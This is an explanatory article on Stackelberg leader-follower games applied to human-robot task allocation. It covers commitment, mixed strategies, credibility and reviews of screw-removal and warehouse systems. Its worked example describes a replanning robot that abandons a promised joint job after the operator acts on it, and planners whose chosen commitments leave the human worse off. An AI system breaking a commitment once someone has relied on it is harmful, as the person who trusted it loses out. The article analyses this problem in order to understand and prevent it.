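# Stackelberg leadership in human-robot task allocation and the credibility of an AI system's commitments

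## Leaders, followers and the division of shared work

Task allocation means deciding which jobs in a shared task a human does, which a machine does, and in what order. It comes up wherever a person and a robot arm work side by side, mostly in factories and warehouses. Engineers have tried many methods, including game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. One game-theoretic model is the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower sees the commitment before choosing. The robot can be the leader, and *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025) models order picking in a warehouse this way. The robot first sets how much help it will give, and the human operator then decides how much effort to put in.

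### Sharing a work cell

A work cell is the area of a factory floor where a robot and its operator work. *Learning Action Duration and Synergy in Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) simulates a simple one, in which a human and a robot arm on a rail share a table holding eighteen cubes. Only the human can reach the six white cubes, only the robot can reach the six orange ones, and both can reach the six blue ones in the middle. Only the blue cubes therefore need to be allocated. They also bring the human and robot into the same space, so the robot drops to half speed when the human comes near and stops when any part of the human comes nearer still. Other jobs need both partners at once. The industrial example in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) has three tasks in sequence: one for the human and robot together,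 one for the human only, and one that either could do, which is assigned to the robot.

For a long time, the division of work between humans and robots followed fixed ideas about what each does well. Humans got the work that called for judgement or flexibility, and robots got whatever was repetitive, precise or dangerous. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, review newer systems that reassign jobs during the work, for instance when the operator tires. They use "role" to cover both the jobs an agent does and whether it behaves as leader, follower or assistant. One system they describe is already structured like a game between players with different goals. The robot's goal is a short production cycle, and the human's is low stress, which the system estimates from an electrocardiogram.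 Each can either adapt to the other's goal or not.

A robot can move first physically, for example by picking up a part before the human decides what to do next. But most allocation systems move first by issuing a plan that assigns jobs to both sides, and the human fits in. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reverses this order. The human starts on any job they like, a camera tracks their hands, and the robot picks a job that does not interfere with the object they are handling. In a trial with fourteen people, the system did not increase their perceived workload. Leadership by the machine is therefore a design choice, and a designer who makes it should be able to show its benefit.

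### Two players, two choices each

Suppose the robot can either work through its own queue of jobs or help at the human's bench, and the human can either work alone or start a job that takes two, such as fastening a panel while the robot holds it in place. Robots in real cells also have both kinds of work. In *Evaluation of Human-Robot Collaboration Models for Fluent Operations in Industrial Tasks* (2017), a robot hands large LEGO cubes to a human who builds a tower from them, and it restocks its own supply between deliveries.

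A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. The robot's payoff is the score its designers have set its planning software to maximise, such as jobs finished per hour, and doesn't imply that the robot has wishes. The human's payoff represents whatever the operator cares about, and the designer usually has to estimate it. The table lists the robot's payoff first and the human's second.

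| | Human works alone | Human starts the joint job |
|---|---|---|
| Robot keeps to its queue | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Robot assists | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The payoffs come from Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala's *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, which uses them for two abstract players. They also fit a human and a robot who share a workspace. To start the joint job, the human clears parts out of the shared space, which speeds up the robot's queue and earns the robot 2 points whatever it does next. The robot loses 1 point if it leaves the queue to assist. The human earns 1 point for finishing a job and nothing otherwise. The human can't finish the joint job without the robot, or a solo job if the robot's arm comes to the bench and takes up the room.

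Suppose the robot and the human choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against what the other player does. If the human works alone, the robot gets 2 from keeping to its queue and 1 from assisting. If the human starts the joint job, the robot gets 4 from keeping to its queue and 3 from assisting. Keeping to the queue is the robot's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, so the robot's planner can select it without forecasting the human's choice. The human can read the same table, expects the robot to keep to its queue, and compares 1 point for working alone with 0 for a joint job without help. The human therefore works alone, and the payoffs are 2 for the robot and 1 for the human.

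This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. It is a rather poor one, because if the robot assisted and the human started the joint job, the robot would get 3 instead of 2 and the human would still get 1. Neither player can bring that about alone. If the robot switches to assisting while the human works alone, the robot's payoff drops from 2 to 1. If the human starts the joint job while the robot stays at its queue, the human's payoff drops from 1 to 0.

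### What a commitment changes

A commitment, unlike a statement of intention, restricts one's own later choices. If the robot can make one and the human sees it before choosing, the game can be solved by working back from the human's reply. If the robot commits to its queue, the human works alone and the robot gets 2. If the robot commits to assisting, the human gets 1 from the joint job and 0 from working alone, so the human starts the joint job and the robot gets 3. The robot's best commitment is therefore to assist, which gives the robot 3 and the human 1.

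That is a Stackelberg equilibrium: the leader's best commitment, given that the follower will best respond to it, together with that response. This is the equilibrium when the robot can commit only to a single action. It changes if the robot can commit to choosing at random, as discussed below. The robot does better by giving up the action that was best for it whatever the human did. The human gets 1 point with or without the commitment, so only the robot gains. The outcome also depends on who leads, because if the human committed first, the robot's best response would be its queue either way, and the human could do no better than work alone.

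The leader-follower model comes from a 1934 book by the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). Much of the book is about markets with only two firms. Augustin Cournot had analysed such markets in 1838, assuming that each firm sets its output taking the other's as given. In Stackelberg's model, one firm, the leader, works out how the other will react and chooses its output accordingly. Suppose the price is 24 minus total output, and production costs nothing. In Cournot's model, each firm makes 8 units and earns 64. In Stackelberg's, the leader makes 12 units and earns 72, while the follower's best response is to make 6, which earns it 36.

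Stackelberg did not expect the arrangement to last. In *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, Wako and Ohta quote his view that the firm that gave in would eventually try again to dominate. They add that a firm can force its rival to follow only through aggressive and irrevocable investment, by accumulating stock or building a plant.

### Mixed strategies and ties

A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. A pure strategy is a single action for certain. If the robot commits to assisting with probability $p$ and to its queue with probability $1-p$, the human expects $p$ points from the joint job and $1-p$ from working alone, so the joint job is a best response when $p$ is at least one half. With the human on the joint job, the robot expects $3p + 4(1-p) = 4 - p$, which falls as $p$ rises. The robot therefore does best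 with $p$ at one half, the smallest value that still brings the human to the joint job, and expects 3.5 points.

The extra half point comes at the expense of the human, whose expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.5, less than the human gets with no commitment. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a leader who can commit in this way never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, but their guarantee covers only the leader.

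The scheme also depends on the human knowing the probabilities but not the result of the coin toss. Conitzer (2016) explains why in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. If the robot tossed its coin first and showed the result, the human would work alone after "queue" and start the joint job after "assist". The robot would get 2 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would get by committing to assist.

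At exactly one half the human is indifferent, and the figure of 3.5 assumes that an indifferent human does what suits the robot. Game theorists call this the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The weak version assumes the opposite, that the follower breaks ties against the leader. Write $x$ for the leader's commitment, $BR(x)$ for the follower's best responses to it and $U_L$ for the leader's payoff. The strong version solves

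$$\max_{x}\ \max_{y \in BR(x)} U_L(x,y)$$

and the weak version puts a minimum in place of the second maximum. In the work cell, an indifferent human who works alone leaves the robot with 1.5 instead of 3.5. The robot can avoid the tie by raising $p$ a little: 0.51 yields 3.49, and 0.501 yields 3.499. There is always a slightly better number and never a best one, so the game has no weak equilibrium.

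This is a known defect of the pessimistic, or weak, version. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) finds that when the players also weigh risk, a strong equilibrium exists but a weak one may not. *Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games* (2024), which traces the weak version back to work by Leitmann in 1978, mentions one repair, in which the leader prepares for the worst among all replies that are nearly best for the follower, not just those that are exactly best.

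Most of the literature uses the strong version. A respectable argument for it is von Stengel and Zamir's result that, in almost all games, a leader can get as close as it likes to the strong payoff even if ties go against it. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, accept this and examine the commitment itself. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. Unstable means that the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off, as is the case with the robot's half-and-half commitment.

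Moving slightly away from the tie helps less than it seems to. At $p = 0.51$, a human who works alone after all loses only 0.02 points, so anybody might make that mistake, and it lowers the robot's expected payoff from 3.49 to 1.49. If the robot has committed to assisting for certain, the same mistake loses the human a full point, so it is much less likely. The mixed commitment has the higher payoff if the human responds optimally, but the plain commitment to assist seems the better choice in a work cell with a real person.

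### After the human has started

The discussion so far has assumed that the leader keeps its commitment. In Stackelberg's market, once the follower has settled on 6 units, the leader's best output is 9, which would earn it 81 instead of 72. The commitment might still hold because the leader has already made its 12 units.

The robot has no such warehouse, and its assistance comes after the human's choice. The robot signals that it will assist, the human clears the parts and sets up the panel, and then the robot is due to leave its queue. By that point the robot already has what it stood to gain from the human, a clear shared space. It gets 3 if it assists and 4 if it stays at its queue. The difference of 1 is the temptation, which is what the leader would gain by breaking the commitment after the follower has acted on it. If the robot stays, nobody holds the panel and the human's payoff drops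 from 1 to 0.

A robot can do this without being designed to deceive. Many allocation systems replan as they go, and the one by Merlo and colleagues re-sorts the robot's possible jobs by cost every cycle. A planner that did the same with the payoffs in the table would drop the joint job as soon as the human had started it, because the queue then scores higher.

The leader cannot get the better outcome merely by announcing what it will do, as Conitzer notes for the same game with each of the leader's payoffs lowered by 1. The leader would always gain a point by backing out, the follower would foresee this, and play would return to the simultaneous outcome. In the work cell, that outcome is 2, 1, with the human working alone. Game theorists later formalized this reasoning as subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires each planned choice to still be the best one when the time comes to make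 it. A robot's unsecured promise to assist does not meet this requirement. The economist Eric Maskin credits von Stackelberg's model with anticipating the equilibrium concept.

If the human thinks the robot will turn up with probability $q$, the joint job is worth $q$ and working alone is worth $1-q$, so the human should choose the joint job only if $q$ exceeds one half. The arithmetic is the same as for the mixed commitment, with the human's belief $q$ in place of $p$, which was a property of the robot. The table gives no grounds for a high $q$ and, if anything, supports a $q$ of zero, because a human who knows the robot's payoffs and sees nothing that binds it should expect it to be at its queue.

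A commitment is credible when the other player has good reason to expect the leader to keep it. The Stackelberg model assumes that the follower already has that reason. In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the leader can fully commit. They call this assumption reasonable for their purpose, which is to study what a leader can learn from a follower over repeated play. But an operator who is about to clear the parts and set up the panel needs a reason to believe that the robot will keep its commitment.

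## What the power to commit is worth and what it requires

If the robot in the work cell has already clamped the panel and cannot release it until the human has fastened it, the human can start the joint job without trusting the robot. Only a completed act that nobody can reverse commits a leader without requiring trust. Stackelberg's leading firm was in that position once it had made its 12 units. A robot arm rarely is, because it can go back to its queue after moving to the bench.

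Leadership also does not depend on who physically moves first. In the work cell, the human acts first by clearing the parts away, and the robot then assists or stays at its queue. The robot is still the leader if it committed to its response before the human chose.

### Four ways to go first

A leader can act first, announce an action, commit to a mixed strategy, or commit to a policy that depends on what the follower does. These are easy to confuse, but they have different payoffs in the work cell, where the robot always loses 1 point by assisting.

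| What the robot does before the human chooses | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Announces that it will assist, with nothing to hold it to that | 2 | 1 |
| Clamps the panel irreversibly, or commits to assisting | 3 | 1 |
| Commits to assisting with probability one half | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Commits to a separate reply for each choice the human can make | almost 4 | almost 0 |

The last row is a reverse Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a rule that specifies a reply to each choice the follower could make. The robot's best rule here is to assist one time in a hundred if the human starts the joint job, and to come to the bench anyway and take up the room if the human works alone. The human then expects 0.01 from the joint job and 0 from working alone, so they start the joint job and the robot expects 3.99. A planner with these payoffs and this much power to commit would select this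 rule, even though nobody would design such a robot on purpose.

### Computing the best commitment

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published an efficient method for finding the best mixed commitment in 2006. Whatever the leader commits to, the follower ends up with some action as a best response. The method therefore goes through the follower's actions one at a time and finds the most that the leader could get while making that action a best response. Write $x_i$ for the probability that the leader puts on its action $i$, and $U_L$ and $U_F$ for the two players' payoffs. For a follower action $j$, the problem is

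$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i x_i\,U_L(i,j)$$

subject to

$$\sum_i x_i\,\bigl[U_F(i,j)-U_F(i,k)\bigr]\ \ge 0\ \text{ for every } k,\qquad \sum_i x_i = 1,\qquad x_i\ge 0.$$

The objective and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. The leader solves one program for each follower action, drops any that have no solution, and keeps the commitment with the highest payoff.

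The work cell needs two linear programs, one for each human action. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot assists. To get the human to choose the joint job, the robot maximises $3p+4(1-p)$ subject to $p \ge 1-p$, which gives 3.5 at $p=\tfrac12$. To get the human to work alone, it maximises $p+2(1-p)$ subject to $1-p \ge p$, which gives 2 at $p=0$. The first payoff is higher, so the robot commits to assisting with probability $\tfrac12$.

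By comparison, as Conitzer points out, no known algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium efficiently in every two-player game. But the method is fast only if the leader knows the follower's payoffs. If the leader knows only the possible types of follower and their probabilities, the problem becomes NP-hard, as Albert and colleagues note, so no known method stays fast as the game grows. A robot that works with a changing crew of operators is closer to the hard case.

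Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses the same payoffs in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* and values commitment at 1.5 points, the difference between 3.5 and 2. A deterministic commitment to assist raises the robot's payoff from 2 to 3, and randomising adds the other half point, so the monograph's claim that a leader restricted to deterministic policies captures none of this gain is wrong for this game.

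### Who gains

Commitment cannot hurt the leader, and the proof is short if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. If the leader commits to its own strategy from any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, every action the follower used in that equilibrium is still a best response. The leader therefore gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and its best commitment gives it at least as much. Von Stengel and Zamir also cover followers who break ties differently. The leader's payoff may then fall anywhere in an interval, but that interval is at least as good for the leader as the set of its Nash payoffs.

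The guarantee depends on mixed strategies. A player who commits to rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose, but committing to play each move with probability one third is worth exactly as much as simultaneous play. The same is true of the best mixed commitment in any zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The guarantee also covers only two-player games. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, report that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, so the guarantee doesn't cover a cell with one robot and two operators.

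The human has no similar protection. If the robot assists with probability $p$, a human who responds optimally gets the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. This payoff is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where the robot's payoff is highest. The robot's best mixed commitment therefore leaves the human with only the 0.5 they could guarantee against any robot by tossing a coin to choose between the two jobs.

Making the joint job more valuable to the human does not solve the problem. Suppose it is worth 2 points to the human instead of 1. If the robot committed to always assist, it would get 3 points and the human would get 2. But the robot does better by committing to assist only one time in three, the lowest rate at which the joint job is still worth starting. The robot then expects about 3.67 points and the human about 0.67, which is less than the 1 point the human would get if the robot could not commit. In general,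 if the joint job is worth $v$ to the human, the robot assists with probability $1/(1+v)$, which falls as $v$ rises, and the human expects $v/(1+v)$, which is always below 1.

A designer can prevent this by forbidding the planner to randomise. In the original game, this restriction lowers the robot's score by half a point and restores the human's full point.

### Promises, threats and changes of plan

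A game can be drawn as a tree of decisions, and a subgame is everything in the tree from some point on. The players' strategies are subgame perfect if they form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches.

This requirement rules out empty threats. Suppose there is no commitment in the work cell, and the human chooses first and the robot replies. In one Nash equilibrium, the human starts the joint job and the robot stays at its queue, so the robot gets 4 and the human gets 0. The human gains nothing by working alone instead, because the robot plans to come to the bench and obstruct, which would also leave the human with 0. But if the human did work alone, the robot would get 1 from obstructing and 2 from staying at its queue, so it would not carry out the plan. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the human works alone and the robot stays at its queue, so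 the robot gets 2 and the human gets 1.

The Stackelberg equilibrium is also subgame perfect, but in a different game tree, where the robot has no decision left to make after the human chooses. Conitzer has the impression that most game theorists see this as a different game rather than a different way of solving the same one. Whether a robot can get 3 or only 2 therefore depends on which tree describes the actual machine.

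In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished threats, which attach a penalty to a choice the player wants to prevent, from promises, which attach a reward to a choice it wants to encourage. Carrying out either one will be against the player's interest when the time comes, so both need something to make them credible. When they succeed, the player has to keep the promise but never has to carry out the threat.

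The robot's plain commitment to assist contains both a promise and a threat. The promise is to hold the panel if the human starts the joint job, and the threat is to come to the bench even if the human works alone, which spoils the solo job. The robot loses a point by keeping either one. Without the threat, the human would get 1 from either job and would have no reason to prefer the joint one. So a robot that "always comes to help" may be getting its way because it would spoil the solo job. An operator who always starts the joint job tests the promise every time but never finds out whether the robot would carry out the threat.

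Economists call the trouble with promises time inconsistency, a problem Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made famous in a 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best at the outset but not later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. One of their examples is a government that wants people to expect no flood defences on a flood plain so that nobody will live there. Once houses stand there, however, protecting them is the better policy, and people build because they foresee this.

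Kydland and Prescott argued for fixed rules over the discretion to choose the best policy afresh each time. A robot planner that recomputes the best action in every cycle has this discretion. In the work cell it gets 2, while a cruder planner that can't reconsider its commitment to assist gets 3. Faster or more accurate planning will not remove this difference, because the first planner makes no mistake at any step.

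A leader's lack of commitment can also make the follower less willing to reveal what it can do. Albert and colleagues describe the "ratchet effect", which earlier economists found in a two-stage model of a principal and an agent. The agent deliberately underproduces at first, because good results would bring a more demanding schedule later. An operator might work slowly in front of an adaptive robot for the same reason, unless something stops the robot from raising the afternoon's pace after the operator works quickly in the morning.

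### Commitments that only narrow the options

Real commitments often rule out some actions without committing the leader to a particular one. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Commitment*, give the example of a fishing company that sends out part of its fleet. Competitors can count the boats, which limit the catch, but they can't see how much the company has decided to catch within that limit. In the paper's model, the leader publicly picks one set of actions from a given menu of sets. The leader and the follower then choose their actions at the same time, and the leader must choose from the set it picked. The model is the same as Stackelberg's if every set on the menu contains a single action, and the same as Cournot's if the menu has only one set, containing every action.

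A leader can benefit from even a crude restriction on its own choices. In one of the paper's examples, each of two firms produces 5/11 of a unit if neither can commit, and a leader with full commitment produces 1. If the leader can commit only by installing equipment that makes it produce at least 3/2, it still does so, because it earns 0.15 with the equipment and about 0.12 with no commitment. With full commitment it would earn 0.40.

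Other menus make the leader worse off than having no commitment. Suppose the same firm must choose between producing more than 1/8 and at most 1/3, or producing anything outside that range. In one equilibrium, it picks the narrow range, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.08. It avoids the wider option because its rival would then expect it to produce only 1/8 and would produce a lot itself, which would make 1/8 the firm's best available quantity. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that if the sets are intervals that do not overlap, the leader's payoff always lies between what it gets with no commitment and what it gets with full commitment.

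They also have a general formula for temptation. If the leader has committed to $x$ and the follower has best responded to it, the leader's gain from choosing $\tilde{x}$ instead is

$$\eta(\tilde{x},x)=U_L\bigl(\tilde{x},BR(x)\bigr)-U_L\bigl(x,BR(x)\bigr).$$

If $x$ is assisting and $\tilde{x}$ is staying at the queue, this is $4-3=1$. A partial commitment can support $x$ only if it rules out every action for which $\eta$ is positive.

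For the robot, committing to a minimum level of assistance therefore works as well as committing to an exact one. Whatever the human does, the robot gets one more point from its queue than from assisting, so it always gains by assisting less. If it must assist at least half the time, it will assist exactly half the time, and its payoff is the same 3.5 as under full commitment. An upper limit wouldn't help, because the robot would still reduce its assistance to zero.

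The leader's power to commit also depends on which of its actions the follower can tell apart. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) studies a leader some of whose actions look identical to the follower, such as sending a guard to either of two hidden posts. The leader can commit to how often it uses each group of identical-looking actions, but within a group it will always choose the action with the highest payoff. In the paper's main example, the leader has four actions and gets 2 with no commitment, 6.5 with full commitment, and 3.5 if the follower can tell only the first two actions from the last two. The leader gets less than 6.5 in the last case because the action that made full commitment so valuable now looks the same as one that always gives the leader a higher payoff, so the follower has no reason to expect the leader to use it.

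Suppose the human in the work cell can't tell whether the robot will assist or stay at its queue until after the parts are clear. Both of the robot's actions are then in one group, and the robot's payoff falls back to 2.

### The four conditions

The argument that a robot and a human will play a Stackelberg equilibrium has four premises.

1. **Binding.** The leader cannot revise its commitment.
2. **Observation.** The follower sees the commitment before choosing.
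3. **Response.** The follower best responds, and the leader can predict the response.
4. **Order.** The follower cannot commit first.

If all four premises hold, the human chooses the best reply to the robot's commitment. The robot's planner correctly predicts the reply to each possible commitment and selects the one that gives the robot the highest payoff. The conclusion follows, but the work cell shows how much it depends on each premise.

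Without a binding commitment, the human can only trust the robot, and a human who does can end up with nothing. The glossary in Garrido-Merchán gives frozen weights, meaning neural network parameters that no longer change, as the machine-learning counterpart of a credible commitment. Freezing the weights prevents further training from altering the policy. But the frozen policy could be one that stays at the queue whenever the human has cleared the parts, and the human can't tell whether it is from the freezing alone.

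A binding commitment that the human doesn't observe can be worse than no commitment. If the robot must assist but the human doesn't know this and works alone, the robot comes to the bench and gets in the way, and the payoffs are 1 and 0, the lowest in the game for both players. A mixed commitment is even harder to observe, because a single job shows only whether the robot came.

Much of the applied work on Stackelberg commitment is on security games, where researchers have a good reason to assume that the attacker observes the defender's strategy. Guards patrol an airport every day, and an attacker can watch them for weeks before choosing a target. Conitzer stresses that the argument works only if the attacker actually watches first. An operator on a first shift with a new robot has not seen it work, and even an experienced operator may have only a noisy impression of what it does.

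To see what the response condition contributes, let $h(p)$ be the probability that the human starts the joint job when the robot has committed to assisting with probability $p$. The robot's expected payoff is

$$h(p)(4-p)+\bigl(1-h(p)\bigr)(2-p)=2-p+2h(p).$$

The $-p$ term is what the robot loses by assisting, and $2h(p)$ is what it gains from the human's cooperation. The benefit of commitment comes entirely from $h$, which depends on how the human responds. A robot that commits to always assisting gets more than the 2 points it would get without commitment only if the human then starts the joint job more than half the time.

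The formula also shows how a learning robot could fail to discover the value of commitment. If its training treats the human's behaviour as fixed, raising $p$ always lowers its score, so it learns never to assist. According to Garrido-Merchán, such training omits the second term of the leader's gradient, which accounts for how the follower's behaviour will change in response. The gradient is the calculation that determines how a learning system adjusts its parameters. Here the full gradient is $-1+2h'(p)$, so assisting more often is worthwhile wherever the human's willingness rises by more than half a point of probability for each point of $p$.

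Predicting the response also requires a good estimate of the human's payoffs. Suppose the designer believes the joint job is worth 1 to the human when it is really worth 0.8. The robot assists with probability 0.51, which the designer expects to be just enough for the human to choose the joint job. But the human needs a probability of at least 0.56, so they work alone, and the robot loses as much as it would from a human mistake. A commitment to assist for certain would still have worked, because the human would then prefer the joint job if it were worth anything.

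Bulinski and colleagues find that large drops like this are normal for mixed commitments. They define the gap as the amount the leader loses if an indifferent follower picks the wrong action. If the leader's payoffs are random draws from a wide range, the best commitment is very unlikely to be a mixed one with a small gap. In the work cell, the gap is 2 points, which is more than the ability to commit is worth.

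The order condition determines which side can exploit the other. Suppose the factory forbids operators to start a joint job unless the robot is certain to assist, and the robot's planner has to take this rule as given. If the robot commits to assisting with any probability below 1, the human works alone and the robot gets at most 2. The robot therefore commits to always assisting, which gives it 3 and the human 1. By committing first, the human's side recovers the half point it lost under the mixed commitment. This requires the rule, because an operator who was free to choose would start the joint job with a robot that assisted 90 per cent of the time. An operator who can override the robot has some of the same power.

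### Where credibility enters

The first two premises, that the robot's commitment is binding and that the human observes it, give the human reason to believe the robot. The Stackelberg model assumes these premises and doesn't derive them. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, include both in their definition of the follower, who chooses after having observed "the irrevocable commitment of the leader".

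A leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and neither player gains by disobeying if the other obeys. Both players' incentives to obey can be written as linear inequalities. Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk found that the best mixed commitment can be computed with a single linear program, which maximises the leader's payoff while keeping only the follower's inequalities. The leader does no worse, Conitzer explains, because removing constraints can never lower a maximum.

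The deleted inequalities would have required that the leader have no reason to disobey. Only one of them matters in the work cell. Switching from assisting to the queue always gains the robot 1 point, so if it assists with probability $p$, the inequality is $-p\ge 0$. Restoring it forces $p$ to be zero, so the human works alone and the robot gets 2 points instead of 3.5.

The robot's gain from being credible comes from having the power to commit before the human chooses. That gain could justify spending up to 1 point per job on a latch that keeps the arm from returning to its queue after the human has begun. It does not ensure that the robot keeps its word, because without the latch the incentive to return to the queue is as large as ever once the parts are out of the way.

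## Task-allocation systems that use the Stackelberg model

The main task-allocation systems built on the Stackelberg model have no such latch. Most do not need one, because their designers set up the game so that the leader either gains nothing by reversing its choice or never has the chance to. This makes the planners simpler, but it also makes the results weak evidence about whether an operator should believe a robot that would gain by leaving.

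### Removing screws with the human in the lead

*Stackelberg model-based human-robot collaboration in removing screws for product remanufacturing* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which a human and a cobot, a robot built to work close to people, unscrew old products. Unscrewing makes up 39.9 per cent of disassembly operations, according to the paper. The human can remove any screw, but the cobot removes only those in good condition because rusted ones need more torque than it can apply. For safety, the human is the Stackelberg leader, and the cobot has to plan around a zone that extends 15 cm from the human during work on a normal screw and 25 cm during work on a rusted one, which takes both hands.

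Each player's payoff is a weighted sum that is higher when the players are far apart, when the next screw is near, and when the player finishes a job instead of breaking it off or standing idle. The human's payoff also includes penalties for choosing a normal screw and for interrupting the cobot. Zhou and colleagues added the first penalty because the simulated human might otherwise pick the easy screws.

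A real operator might prefer the easy screws too, so the formula describes what the designers want the human to do, which may differ from what the human wants. The weights also reflect what the designers want. A search program tries many combinations of weights and keeps those that give the shortest total time and the best safety score, which depends on the distance between human and cobot. In an example with 16 screws, every plan made with tuned weights could be completed, compared with 62.1 per cent of the plans made without tuning.

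To find the equilibrium, the planner works out the cobot's best reply to each screw the human could take next, then selects the human's action with the highest payoff given those replies. This is a Stackelberg calculation, but Zhou and colleagues also require the result to be a Nash equilibrium. They describe the human and the cobot as adjusting to each other in turn until neither can gain by changing again.

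A leader that may adjust its choice after seeing the follower's reply has not committed to anything. Suppose the robot in the work cell led in this way. It starts by assisting, and the human responds by choosing the joint job. The robot then returns to its queue and the human switches to working alone, the same outcome they would reach without a leader. This procedure can preserve a Stackelberg outcome only if the leader's choice is already a best response to the follower's, in which case the leader has no reason to change it and commitment adds nothing.

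In this system, the human leads mainly in the sense that the cobot gives way to them. That is a sensible rule for a shared workspace. The operator rarely has to decide whether to believe the cobot, because it responds to what the human has already done, but still has to trust it to stay out of the safety zone.

Zhou and colleagues first compared the planner with a simpler one in four small calculated cases of three or four screws. In the simpler planner, the human and the cobot each choose the pair of actions that suits them best and carry out their own half, whatever the other does. In two cases this sent the cobot into the human's safety zone, and the plan failed. In the other two, the Stackelberg planner cut the total time from 31.3 to 20.3 seconds and from 28.4 to 18.6 seconds. However, the simpler planner also leaves out the two penalties in the human's payoff, and Zhou and colleagues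 attribute the time saved in both cases to those penalties. The comparison therefore can't show how much the leader-follower structure contributed.

The advantage was smaller in the example with 16 screws, where the best times over 200 runs of each planner were 85.7 and 89.6 seconds. Zhou and colleagues also ran their planner in a laboratory, with a UR5 robot arm, one operator and 13 screws. They report the resulting schedule, but they don't compare it with another planner's or say what the operator expected the arm to do.

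### Warehouse robots that keep track of trust

In *Synergy Over Spiral*, the cobot leads. At each of 50 picking tasks it offers low help, such as following the worker around, or high help, such as taking over the transport. The worker sees the offer and chooses normal or high effort. The worker's payoff is the reward for items picked minus a cost for fatigue. The cobot's payoff is

$$U_C = R_H(a_H) - P,$$

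where $R_H$ is the worker's reward, which depends only on the worker's effort $a_H$, and $P$ is a penalty that applies only if the worker's fatigue passes a threshold of 80. With two actions on each side, the cobot can find the subgame perfect equilibrium of each task by comparing the worker's replies to its two offers.

The formula subtracts nothing for helping. Once the worker has chosen an effort level, $R_H$ is fixed, and withdrawing help could only tire the worker more and bring the penalty closer. The cobot's temptation is therefore never above zero. In the work cell, the difficulty came entirely from the 1 point the robot loses by assisting. Without that loss, the robot would have no reason to return to its queue, and a human who knew this would have no reason to doubt its commitment to help.

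The simulation also gives the worker a level of trust between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a successful interaction, and falls by 0.10 after a minor failure or 0.50 after a severe one. The first version counted an interaction as a success if the worker's effort matched the level of help. It therefore recorded a failure when simulated workers accepted high help and kept to a normal pace, although this was the best choice under their payoffs. Trust fell to zero and productivity to 50, its minimum. The second version counted an interaction as a success if the help reduced the worker's fatigue cost. Trust rose to nearly 1 and productivity to 98.

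The paper presents this as a near doubling of productivity. But the two versions use different assumptions about what makes a worker trust a cobot, so the figures compare two theories about people rather than two ways of running a warehouse. The simulation included no real workers, and only an experiment with them could show which theory is closer to the truth.

A further version added a 10 per cent chance of a random disruption at each task. After a severe failure, the cobot had to offer high help for the next three tasks. This is the closest any of these systems comes to a binding commitment, since the cobot cannot choose low help during those tasks, whatever its payoff. With the rule, final trust was 0.95 instead of 0.60, and final fatigue was 72.5 instead of 87.5. Productivity was 50 either way, so the restored trust brought no extra picks. The simulated worker did not need to know about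 the rule, because trust recovered as each helpful task counted as another success, and would have recovered the same way if the cobot had helped three times by chance.

*A Stackelberg Trust-Based Human–Robot Collaboration Framework for Warehouse Picking* (Liu, Guo and Ma, 2025) models a robot that decides whether to pick an item that is difficult for it, for example because the label is damaged, or leave it to the worker. The worker sees this choice and, if the robot picks the item, decides whether to check the result. A robot pick is the fastest option if the worker doesn't check it and the slowest if the worker does. The robot maximises the pair's speed, allowing for the worker's fatigue, while keeping accuracy above a set minimum.

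Liu and colleagues do not assume that the worker best responds, because they argue that people can't work out the best reply while picking items all day. In their model, the probability of a check depends on the type of item and on the worker's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot can't observe this trust, so it keeps a probability for each level and revises these after every item with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. It then simulates each available strategy several rounds ahead and chooses the best.

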